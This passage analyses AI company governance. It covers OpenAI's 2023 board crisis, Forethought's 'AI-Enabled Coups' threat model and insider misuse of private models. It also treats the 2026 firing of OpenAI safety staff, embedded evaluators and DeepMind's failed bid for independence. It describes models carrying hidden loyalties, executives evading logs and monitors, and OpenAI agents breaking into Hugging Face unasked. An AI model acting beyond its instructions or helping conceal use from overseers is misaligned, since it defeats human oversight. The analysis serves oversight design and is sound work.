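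McCauley had joined the board in 2018, cautiously optimistic about a nonprofit structure designed to resist investors. In testimony heard at the 2026 trial, she said that the structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). In the model's terms, *E* was low, and the board relied on the chief executive to raise it.

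By November 2023 the board had six members. They included Altman and Greg Brockman, who was both OpenAI's president and the board's chairman. The others were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three independent directors without equity: Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora. If Altman and Brockman opposed a dismissal, all four of the others had to support it to make a majority.

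Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. In an October 2025 deposition, he said this had not been feasible until a series of departures left a board whose majority was not obviously friendly to Altman. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He did not send it to Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

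Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Her recorded testimony in 2026 supported part of the memo. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports her saying that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite. But Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he had relied on Murati's word for several accusations and had not checked them with the other people involved. Musk's suit failed because it was filed too late, so the court never ruled on whether Altman had misled the board.

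### From dismissal to return

The directors told Murati on the evening of Thursday 16 November that she would be interim chief executive the next day. On Friday she called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman about the change at noon. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and the board had not consulted it.

In its public statement, OpenAI (2023), the board said it dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which hindered their oversight. It gave no other reason and described no particular incident. The directors also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to keep his job. He resigned within hours, as did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and several others. Many more employees told Altman and Brockman that they would leave too.

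On Saturday Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., to employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and unvested equity would cost about $25 billion. Over the weekend, OpenAI's remaining directors also spoke with Anthropic about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever opposed the merger and recalled the other directors as much more supportive, but Toner denied that they were, according to Marketing AI Institute. The talks ended quickly. A merger would probably have needed Microsoft's consent, because its 2019 investment gave it an effective veto over mergers and changes of structure.

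On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who was trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues to lead a new research team. Microsoft also said that it remained committed to OpenAI and looked forward to working with Shear (Nadella 2023, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*).

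By Monday employees were signing a letter in which they threatened to move to Microsoft unless Altman returned. Gadinis (2026) counts more than 700 employees in the revolt. Sutskever also signed, three days after voting to dismiss Altman.

Many of the staff had money at stake because they had been expecting to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital. According to the *Harvard Law Review*'s *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), outside investors began pulling out of such purchases during the crisis and considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. The sale to Thrive closed in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. An employee whose shares had been worth $1 million at the earlier price could now sell them for about $2.8 million, whereas they might have been worth nothing if OpenAI had collapsed.

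On Tuesday Altman negotiated over a new board while texting Microsoft's executives about candidates. GeekWire reports that Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March. The names became public only when Nadella testified in May 2026. He said that Altman had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored Nadella's views.

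That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. The new board consisted of D'Angelo, the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and Bret Taylor, who became chairman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Altman had to give up his own board seat, which he regained in 2024, and accept an investigation into his conduct.

### Why the board lost

The board had valid authority to dismiss Altman, and its decision took legal effect without needing to be overturned in court. Two other people ran OpenAI before he returned. California Insider reports Altman's testimony that the outgoing directors rehired him and appointed their own replacements. Because these steps required their consent, the directors could still bargain after they had lost control of the company, which helps explain why D'Angelo stayed on the board and Altman accepted the investigation.

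The board had prepared badly. Murati had less than a day's notice, and although she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, she soon wanted him back. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) summarises her deposition, in which she said that the board's process could not be trusted and that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Shear, the board's own choice of chief executive, also threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. If he had not seen the evidence, the board could hardly expect hundreds of employees to trust its decision.

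Sutskever blamed the directors' inexperience for a rushed process. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. Toner testified that the board had acted on a pattern of behaviour, not a single event. Such a pattern is a reasonable ground for dismissal but hard to explain in a short statement. Some of the evidence was also too weak to publish. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Sutskever's memo dealt with a dispute over that review, but he said in his deposition that he did not know whether it had taken place.

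The board had a reason to act quickly and in secret. Altman might have learned of a long investigation and tried to win over one of the four directors whose votes the board needed to remove him. This explains why the directors told so few people before Friday, but not why they explained so little afterwards.

**The staff's wealth.** The share sale gave employees a strong financial reason to want Altman back, but the letter is poor evidence of how much that reason mattered, because people could also have signed out of loyalty to Altman, anger at an unexplained decision, fear for the company's mission, or a wish to stay with their colleagues. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman even though he also held OpenAI shares, and he later said he had not worried about losing his equity that weekend. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) puts his stake at about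 $7 billion by the time of the trial.

**Dependence on Microsoft.** Employees were already threatening to resign on Friday night, two days before Microsoft's offer, but the offer made their threat much harder to resist. Researchers could have found good jobs at many companies without it, but they would probably have scattered and lost their unvested shares. The offer meant they could expect to stay together at a company that had enough computing power and already held a licence to OpenAI's technology. The board could not wait for their anger to pass, because OpenAI might have few staff left by then.

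McCauley testified that Nadella seemed to want the old leadership back, while Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, as People Matters reports. He testified that he mainly wanted to stop the team from going to a competitor. Both accounts could be true, and the effect on the board was much the same either way. Microsoft depended on OpenAI too. Nadella told the court that investing in OpenAI had meant "taking a massive dependency" on it, according to GeekWire. This dependence gave Microsoft a reason to act quickly, and the board might have used it to win Microsoft's support if it had shown Nadella evidence beforehand. But Nadella complained that the directors never gave him clear answers, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

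Altman has said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure. This one failed attempt is weak evidence for the stronger claim that no nonprofit board could ever dismiss a popular chief executive whose company needs billions of dollars from investors. The board acted with four votes, second-hand evidence, a successor who had not committed herself and a share sale under way. A board with verified proof of a serious crime might have kept Murati's support, and Microsoft would have had a harder time offering Altman a job.

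The board probably lost the staff in the first two days mainly by staying silent. After Microsoft's offer, holding out would have done more damage than the directors would accept. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Toner replied, as he remembered it, that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. A nonprofit board can in principle take that view, because it has no shareholders to protect. Sutskever disagreed, and by then he wanted Altman back. Staff have power in such a dispute because they are hard to replace, so their power will shrink as AI does more of their work.

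### The pull towards profit

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats the crisis as part of a longer process. The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use it for the tendency of listed companies to give up social commitments under market pressure. In their account, a bidder offers to buy a responsible company and make it more profitable by dropping those commitments. Suppose a shareholder would gain $1,000 by accepting the offer but would pay $5,000 to prevent the resulting harm. She would refuse if her decision settled the outcome. But if it has only a one in 10,000 chance of doing so, refusing is worth about 50 cents to her, so she accepts. Directors who expect this may drop the commitments themselves to keep bidders away.

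OpenAI was not publicly traded, and its investors could not sell control of it to a bidder. The note argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from shareholders but gave large financial interests to groups with more power than shareholders. These "superstakeholders", as it calls them, are employees with valuable equity and suppliers, such as Microsoft, that are also investors. Shareholders who dislike a cautious decision can sell their shares, but researchers can stop work and a cloud provider can withhold computing power. Start-ups create this problem when they pay for scarce talent and computing power partly with claims on future profits, because they cannot pay entirely in cash.

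The argument explains well why a board without shareholders could still lose to people who wanted the company to grow. It is weaker as a general prediction. The note calls its account of OpenAI's crisis speculation, and equity does not always decide what people do, as Sutskever's vote showed. Officials with legal powers and no shares can also resist the pressure to grow, as two attorneys general did at OpenAI in 2025.

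Staff who care most about safety may add to the drift by leaving. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI, testified that she left after learning in 2024 that the company would dissolve her team. When such people leave, the remaining staff are less likely to support a cautious board in the next dispute, regardless of how many shares they own.

The law scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter worry about the opposite danger. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) summarises their argument that investors supply these companies' capital, but directors they did not elect can override their interests for a social mission. On this view, the staff and Microsoft may have rescued OpenAI from four people who could have destroyed it by mistake. This concern is fair for a board that had not verified its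 evidence. But giving investors the last word would do little to stop a chief executive from misusing AI in ways that made those investors richer.

The note suggests changing what the superstakeholders gain. A company could give employees more shares if it avoided accidents and met safety goals, with an outside body such as Anthropic's trust measuring the results. But such shares usually depend on about three years of performance, and some dangers may take longer to appear. A company could also raise cash through bonds that it need not repay if it keeps to its mission, and pay employees and suppliers with that cash instead of shares. At the scale of frontier AI, however, it is unlikely to find enough investors willing to accept those terms.

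### What makes a board's power real

A board needs its own sources of information, because a chief executive who disagrees with the directors has a reason to keep them ignorant. The directors could meet safety researchers without executives present and have a direct right to see records of who used unreleased models, and for what. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which others can verify, from soft information, which they must take on trust. Sutskever's memo contained a lot of soft information. If a chief executive had used a model to break into a regulator's email, a protected log of that use would be hard information that the directors could show to staff, investors and a court.

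Part-time directors cannot collect and check such evidence by themselves, so they also need staff who report to them and whom the chief executive cannot fire. OpenAI's nonprofit had no such staff in 2023. Even a few investigators could have interviewed the people named in Sutskever's memo.

Independent counsel can protect witnesses, preserve records and tell directors what they may lawfully publish. Lawyers should also read the company's main contracts before a dismissal to find out what a supplier or investor could do in response. At OpenAI, they needed to know how much of the technology Microsoft could keep using if the staff left.

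Both staff and counsel should be in place before a crisis, because bringing in new people makes a leak more likely. If each person who knows about an inquiry has a 5% chance of revealing it, three people will keep it secret 86% of the time, but ten will do so only 60% of the time. A board whose investigators regularly review executives' conduct can also ask questions without signalling that a dismissal is near.

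The board needs a successor who has seen the evidence and agreed to stay under pressure. To keep the company running, the successor must be able to reassure employees about their pay and shares and speak to the main suppliers within hours. OpenAI's board had three chief executives in three days, counting Altman, and both of his replacements ended up on his side. If the evidence is incomplete, a board might suspend the chief executive during an investigation. This would be easier to defend than a dismissal but would leave him free to organise support.

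Finally, directors must give **public reasons** that are specific enough for others to judge. They may need to withhold names and private messages, and a false accusation could expose them to a lawsuit. But staff decide quickly whom to believe, and a chief executive can talk to them while the board's lawyers are still drafting a statement. After Altman's return, OpenAI hired a law firm to investigate his dismissal. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director with close ties to Musk, testified that her biggest concern was that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

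## Which structures could stop insiders from misusing AI

OpenAI's staff were able to help bring back a dismissed chief executive in 2023 because the company could not run without them. A chief executive who wanted to misuse AI would also need engineers to run the model, remove its safeguards and keep the project secret. If AI could do the engineers' work, staff would be a weaker check on misuse, and the company's governance structure would have to replace that check.

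### AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes the extreme case of insider misuse, in which one person or a small group uses AI to seize control of a country. They think leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials are most likely to try, and that even established democracies are at risk. Their analysis concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion, weapons design and cyberattack.

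Leaders now depend on soldiers, officials and employees, who may refuse orders. A leader whose AI workforce obeyed only him would no longer need their cooperation. This could happen openly. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company's AI systems working as engineers carry out any legal instruction because managers argued that further ethical limits would slow the work.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, secretly working for one person while appearing to serve everyone else. Company executives are best placed to arrange this, particularly once AI has replaced most of their researchers. A hidden loyalty might then pass from one generation of models to the next and eventually reach the AI systems used by governments and armed forces.

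Exclusive access is dangerous even if no government adopts the technology. Companies use new models internally for months before release, and they have good reasons to withhold dangerous ones for longer. In 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit security flaws by itself, to its own staff and a few outside organisations. Limits like this keep the capability away from criminals, but they also mean that fewer people have it. Forethought thinks companies may later restrict their own employees too, while a chief executive demands unmonitored access, arguing that it saves time or reduces legal liability.

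These conditions reinforce one another. For example, someone with sole access to the best model could use it to hide a loyalty that auditors using weaker models would miss.

### Doubts about the threat

Forethought wrote in April 2025 that such a coup would require AI far more capable than any that existed at the time. That is less reassuring now, at least for cyberattacks. Other reasons to doubt the threat have weakened less. Armed forces are usually cautious about new weapons, methods of detecting hidden loyalties may improve as fast as methods of creating them, and rival companies with equally strong models could keep one another in check.

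A coup also needs several unlikely things to happen together. Suppose it needs a company with a large lead, a leader willing to try, a plot that stays secret and a government that fails to respond, and that each has a one in five chance. If they are independent, the chance of all four is 0.16%. But a large lead would probably make the plot easier to hide and the government slower to respond, and it might make the leader more willing to try. If it raised the chance of each of the other three to one half, the chance of all four would be 2.5%, about sixteen times as high. Nobody has good data for these figures, which is a reason to distrust confident estimates in either direction.

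Insiders need much less to misuse AI in ways short of a coup. A chief executive who wanted to break into a regulator's email would need only a model that is good at hacking and a few willing helpers, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone asking them to. Safeguards against insiders are therefore worth having even if a coup is very unlikely.

### Safeguards and who could remove them

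Forethought recommends that developers start with the model spec, the document that describes how a model should behave. Models should follow the law and refuse to help anyone bypass the company's security or plant a hidden loyalty in a model. Companies should log how their staff use models and review the logs for patterns, because a single request may look harmless on its own. Auditors, ideally from outside the company, should examine models together with their training data and code. Using a model without safeguards should require several people's permission, and the security should hold against even the most senior executives.

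Forethought also wants more people to be able to intervene. It recommends strong independent boards, whistleblower protections, and several human teams that each control a different stage of development, even when AI could do all the work. It also says that employees, government officials, legislators from every major party and expert bodies should know what the most powerful models can do and who is using them.

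Forethought acknowledges that a chief executive could remove many of these safeguards. It replies that some, such as the terms of a government contract, can't be changed without another party's consent, and that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. That may be true of someone who drifts into misuse, but a determined executive would look for ways round the rules. Forethought advises keeping the burden of safeguards low. If logging slows every researcher down, an executive can cite the delays as a reason to switch it off, and most of the staff will welcome the change.

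### Staff cooperation as a check

People who refuse unlawful orders have often limited what leaders can do, and company employees can also resign or tell someone outside. This check weakens as a project needs fewer people. Suppose a project needs twenty engineers, each with a 10% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is 88%. If AI does most of the work and the project needs only two engineers, the chance falls to 19%. Both figures may be too high, because people influence one another and an executive would choose helpers for their loyalty, but it is still much easier to find two loyal people than twenty.

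Staff can also use their leverage to protect a chief executive, as the employees who signed the 2023 letter did, so replacing staff with AI would not always help him against the board. If the AI systems take instructions from whoever holds the office, directors could dismiss him without fearing that the work would stop. But he might keep control of the AI workforce after losing his job if the systems obey him personally.

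A company has to settle who controls access to its systems before a dispute begins, mostly through passwords and permissions. For example, it could give two directors the means to cut off an executive's access without help from the executive or the engineers who report to him. A certificate of incorporation does not normally cover these arrangements, although they could determine whether a dismissal takes effect.

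AI systems that refuse unlawful requests could replace some of the refusals that used to come from staff. This safeguard works only if executives cannot use a version that lacks it. Companies make such versions for research, so the people who control access to them need some independence from the chief executive.

### A chief executive's private model

Three hypothetical companies have each just trained a model far stronger than anything on sale. At each one, the chief executive tells the board that the results were disappointing, restricts the model to himself and four engineers, and starts using it for his own purposes. A nonprofit controls the first company, as at OpenAI. A trust elects most of the second company's board, as at Anthropic. At the third, the chief executive founded the company and holds a majority of the votes, as at Meta. The times in the table are rough estimates.

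| | Nonprofit-controlled | Trust-controlled | Founder-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would find out | The engineers, then the safety committee or board if someone tells them | The engineers, then the directors or trustees if someone tells them | The engineers, then the directors if someone tells them |
| Time to find out | Months, or never | Months, or never | Months, or never |
| Who could order it stopped | The safety committee or the board | The board | The board, until the founder replaces it |
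| Time to order it | Hours to days | Days, or weeks if the trust has to change directors first | Days, if the directors dare |
| Who could remove him | The board, or new directors whom the nonprofit appoints | The board, or new directors whom the trust elects | The board, but he could elect new directors who reinstate him |
| Time to remove him | Days to weeks | Days to weeks | Days, but perhaps only briefly |

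**Finding out** is the slowest step at all three companies, and how they elect their boards makes little difference. The four engineers know from the start. Staff who run the data centres might notice that a supposedly abandoned project is still using hardware, but may assume that someone approved it. The chief executive has told the directors that the model failed, so they have no obvious reason to check.

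At the nonprofit-controlled company, the safety committee could act quickly once it learned of the misuse, because a right like that of OpenAI's committee to approve safety and security actions plausibly covers secret use as well as releases. The board could dismiss the chief executive at one meeting. If the board hesitated, the nonprofit could replace the directors, but at OpenAI the two boards overlap, so mostly the same people would make that decision.

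Anthropic's trustees would have to act through their four directors, who could stop the project and dismiss the chief executive on the same day if all four agreed. If one seat were empty or one director sided with him, the trustees would need to appoint a new director, and the notice they must first give a board committee could warn him.

The founder has the least to fear, because he can replace directors who dismiss him. Only a regulator, prosecutor or court could then stop him, and a case might take years. Founder control would work much better against a hired chief executive like Alphabet's, because the founders could get the board to remove him within days.

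Suppose the private model stays secret for 300 days at the trust-controlled company and the board then needs 20 days to remove the chief executive. Perfect election rules would save at most 20 of those 320 days. A monthly review that reliably found the model would save at least 270 days. At the founder-controlled company, the review would give regulators and staff evidence months earlier, though it would not remove the founder.

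### What founding documents leave out

Most of the unusual terms in AI companies' founding documents protect the mission from investors' desire for profit. A chief executive's private model falls largely outside this conflict, because it might cost shareholders nothing and he might sincerely believe he is using it to advance the mission.

A few terms give overseers information. The chair of the OpenAI committee has a right to see what the company's directors see, but this would not reveal the private model because the directors have received false information. Anthropic had to notify its trust before transferring a capable model, but that would not reveal the private model either, since it has never left the company.

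An overseer would need a right to records that the chief executive does not control. Access logs could show who used each model, when, and with how much computing power, and the nonprofit, the trust or an outside auditor could keep a copy that nobody at the company can alter. Logs can give warning if someone reads them in time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that, in a replay, its new monitors flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead. But a replay is an easier test than live monitoring, and an executive might be able to switch the monitors off.

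Logs can't reveal the misuse of a model they don't cover, so an audit should start with the hardware. Suppose a company's chips could do 100 units of work in a month and its known projects account for 88. The auditors would ask what happened to the other 12. Much of the gap might be repairs and idle time, and a chief executive could hide a few running copies of an unlogged model in it. Hiding the training of a frontier model there would be far harder.

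The engineers might also label the private project as routine testing in the records, so auditors need to question staff without executives present. Staff also need a way to reach the safety committee or the trustees directly. A reporting channel through the chief executive's office would be worse than none, because he would learn who had objected.

These rights have drawbacks. A second copy of the logs gives hackers another target, researchers may dislike having outsiders read their work, and an overseer could leak commercial secrets. But a company can limit the records to who used which model and for how long, and allow closer inspection only when something looks wrong.

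### Whether the power to dismiss is enough

One objection is that a board that can dismiss the chief executive doesn't need separate rights to information. It can demand any log or audit, and he will cooperate because he knows it can dismiss him if he refuses. On this view, election rights make every other check effective, while an auditor without a powerful board behind it can only write reports.

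The objection holds for founder-controlled companies. An audit committee at Meta may uncover a great deal, but Zuckerberg can replace its members. Election rights are also more useful for getting information than information is for getting votes. A board that the chief executive does not control can order access logs at its next meeting, but directors at a founder-controlled company gain no votes by reading the logs.

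But the threat of dismissal deters only misconduct that someone is likely to discover. Suppose directors could remove the chief executive 90% of the time if they had proof of misuse, but have only a 10% chance of getting that proof. They would then stop 9% of misuse. Making removal certain would raise that to 10%, while raising the chance of proof to 60% would raise it to 54%. If a founder's voting power cut the chance of removal to 5%, the same increase in the chance of proof would raise the share stopped only from 0.5% to 3%. Information and removal rights each help much more when directors also have the other.

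Directors also have to think to ask for records of a model's use. They won't if they believe the model has failed, and if they trust the chief executive, they may feel that asking would accuse him. If a standing rule requires a review every month, nobody has to accuse him. Dismissal is also drastic, as OpenAI's board discovered in 2023, so directors with no milder option may wait for overwhelming evidence. With good records, they could start by suspending his access to one model.

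### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

Reporting channels depend on staff being willing to use them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

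OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company gave few details. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct by the three and did not link their dismissal to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

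The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He described that communication as his job. Balesni believed the company had put its near-term interests ahead of safety. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account to the Safety and Security Committee and two other safety bodies at OpenAI. Wang had received the email access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, and said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared. All three denied leaking information to the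 press about OpenAI's less easily monitored models.

At the end of October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to explain what the three had shared and why this justified dismissal. Constantin writes that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group. This could support either side, because disappearing messages prevent an employer from checking whether someone has shared secrets, but many people also use them for ordinary privacy.

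A company has to protect its secrets, and working on safety does not entitle someone to decide alone what to disclose. OpenAI has not released enough evidence for outsiders to judge whether it punished serious breaches or used minor ones as a pretext, though it may have more that it cannot fairly publish. None of the three had publicly accused an executive of misusing a model, so the case is only indirect evidence of what would happen to someone who did.

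The case is stronger evidence that unclear rules can deter people from reporting. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies on outside contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI's account is correct. An engineer who knew about a chief executive's private model would see that three colleagues had lost their jobs over sensitive information, but would not know exactly what they had done wrong.

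The lawmakers' letter also describes an earlier failure. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees reportedly warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The employees had taken their concerns to people with a commercial reason to carry on. A direct line to the safety committee would have given someone else the chance to decide.

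OpenAI could reduce the fear by publishing what staff may tell the committee and outside evaluators, as the three researchers asked. It could also let the committee review any proposed dismissal of safety staff. This would help even without a veto, because the committee could interview the employee and see the evidence while he or she still worked there, whereas the three researchers wrote to it after they had left.

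### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have less to fear from a company's chief executive, but many have tested models only shortly before release. Testing at that stage would miss any model the chief executive meant to keep for private use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise when a company uses a model internally, and that evaluators need the same access as employees. Apollo is mainly worried about AI systems escaping human control, but its argument applies equally to secret use by an executive.

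Sam Altman promised such access on 12 September 2026, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots in which Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce will assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI examining models during training, testing and internal use. Their access is limited in scope, but they may publicly explain those limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

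NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) also thinks the programme falls short of the pledge, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

The pilots could reveal weaknesses in monitoring, and insider misuse would be harder to hide once OpenAI fixed them. The pilots are less likely to uncover a private model, because evaluators can easily miss a model that the company conceals from them. If OpenAI refused to give Apollo a complete list of the models in internal use, Apollo's right to publicly describe the limits of its evaluation would help. Evaluators would be much more likely to find the model if they could also compare that list with the hardware records and report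 any discrepancy directly to the safety committee. However, OpenAI can decline to renew a four-month pilot, while a right of inspection in its certificate of incorporation would last until the directors and shareholders voted to remove it.

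## Checks added after founding

A right of inspection is hard to add once a company is running, because the people it would constrain usually have to agree to it. They may agree if they need something in return, such as money or staff, or if a government forces them to. DeepMind's founders spent seven years trying to secure independent control over their technology from Google, and they had the most bargaining power before they sold the company.

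### DeepMind's sale to Google

Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Within a few years, larger companies were offering its researchers two or three times their salaries. Parmy Olson, whose book *Supremacy* covers DeepMind and OpenAI, told the podcast Keen On America that this persuaded Hassabis to consider a sale. Facebook offered $800 million, but the founders wanted a board with some independent members to have legal control of any AGI they built, and Mark Zuckerberg refused. Google offered $650 million and accepted the condition. The founders took Google's lower offer partly because of this promise about governance.

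DeepMind's founders could insist on a promise of ethics oversight because two rich companies wanted the same scarce people. According to Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google*, DeepMind also had plenty of cash and did not need to sell. Hodson reports that Google and DeepMind put the promise into a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. One anonymous source told Hodson that the contract had solid legal force, and another said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement, but said ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

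Accounts differ on what the board did. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) reports that it convened in early 2016 and that its members and agenda were secret. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, says that it met once, and Olson says that the promised board never happened. These accounts may be compatible, since a board could meet once in private without having legal control of a technology. Because the members and the contract were secret, outsiders could not tell whether Google had kept its word.

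DeepMind's health division had a more visible panel of outside reviewers, but they had little power. One of them, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017. People familiar with the event told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was window-dressing, and that Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, replied that its members could speak openly because they owed the company no duty of confidentiality. That freedom had some value, but the panel could not stop Google's plan, announced in November 2018, to absorb the division. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice.

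### The bid for independence

In 2015 Google reorganised itself under a new parent, Alphabet, and told DeepMind's founders that the lab could become a separate company within the group. Olson says the founders spent years working with lawyers to design a "general interest corporation" and approached people such as Barack Obama and Al Gore to join its board. Google signed a term sheet, which summarises a proposed deal, and under it Google would provide $15 billion over ten years. The founders took the whole staff to Scotland to announce the plan.

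In April 2021 Hassabis told DeepMind's staff that the talks with Google about more independence were over. Olson reported this in the Wall Street Journal the next month, and The Verge summarised her findings in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. The founders had argued that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google answered that a nonprofit-like structure made no sense after it had spent so much on DeepMind. Instead, a council made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work. DeepMind told The Verge that it had explored various structures over the years and still had "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support".

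The founders had much less to bargain with by then. Google owned all of DeepMind's shares, no rival could bid for them, and the company had lost £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019. In Hodson's account, Hassabis still had his researchers' loyalty, DeepMind's good publicity, and the sympathy of Google's co-founder Larry Page. But Page stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive in December 2019. The researchers could have threatened to leave together, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Olson says most of them were very disappointed, but their disappointment alone did Google little harm.

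Hassabis later took charge of AI across Google, which may have given him more influence over its models than an outside board would have had. That influence depends on keeping the job. In August 2026 he became DeepMind's chairman and handed daily control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior vice president who reports to Google's chief executive, according to Axios (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Engineers told Nolan that DeepMind was losing some of its independence (*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026). Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research.

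### Whether better terms would have held

The review agreement's main weakness was that Google soon owned DeepMind, the other party to it. If Google broke the contract, DeepMind's directors would have had to decide whether to sue, and Google could replace them. A stronger agreement would have let someone outside both companies enforce it. For example, an independent trust could have held a special share in DeepMind with a veto over any transfer of DeepMind's technology. English company law, like Delaware's, generally protects the rights of a separate class of shares.

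The agreement also took effect only once AGI existed, so Google and the board could have argued for years about whether it did. A right to review every major system from the start would have avoided that argument and given the board practice. But Google might have refused such terms, since Facebook had refused weaker ones. If the founders had stayed independent instead, they would probably have kept losing researchers to richer companies.

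Even with a perfect contract, DeepMind would have needed more money. The promised $15 billion came to $1.5 billion a year, which looked generous at the time because it was more than twice DeepMind's 2019 loss. But it is a small fraction of what Anthropic has since committed to spend on computing. To stay at the frontier, an independent DeepMind would soon have had to ask Google or someone else for more, and that investor could have demanded changes to its governance.

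A veto over DeepMind's technology would also have failed to cover much of the technology that later became important. A different team at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Google could have built on it without DeepMind. Better terms at the sale would probably have kept DeepMind independent for longer, but they would not have given anyone outside Google a say over all its most powerful models. Anthropic's founders could create their trust more easily in 2023 because they still ran the company and did not need an owner's permission.

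### California, New York and the European Union

Lawmakers can impose a check without a company's consent, although companies lobby over the details. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, according to Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained* (2026).

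**Internal governance.** SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk (text reproduced in Counsel Stack, 2025). The framework must describe the company's governance structures, but the law does not require any particular board or committee.

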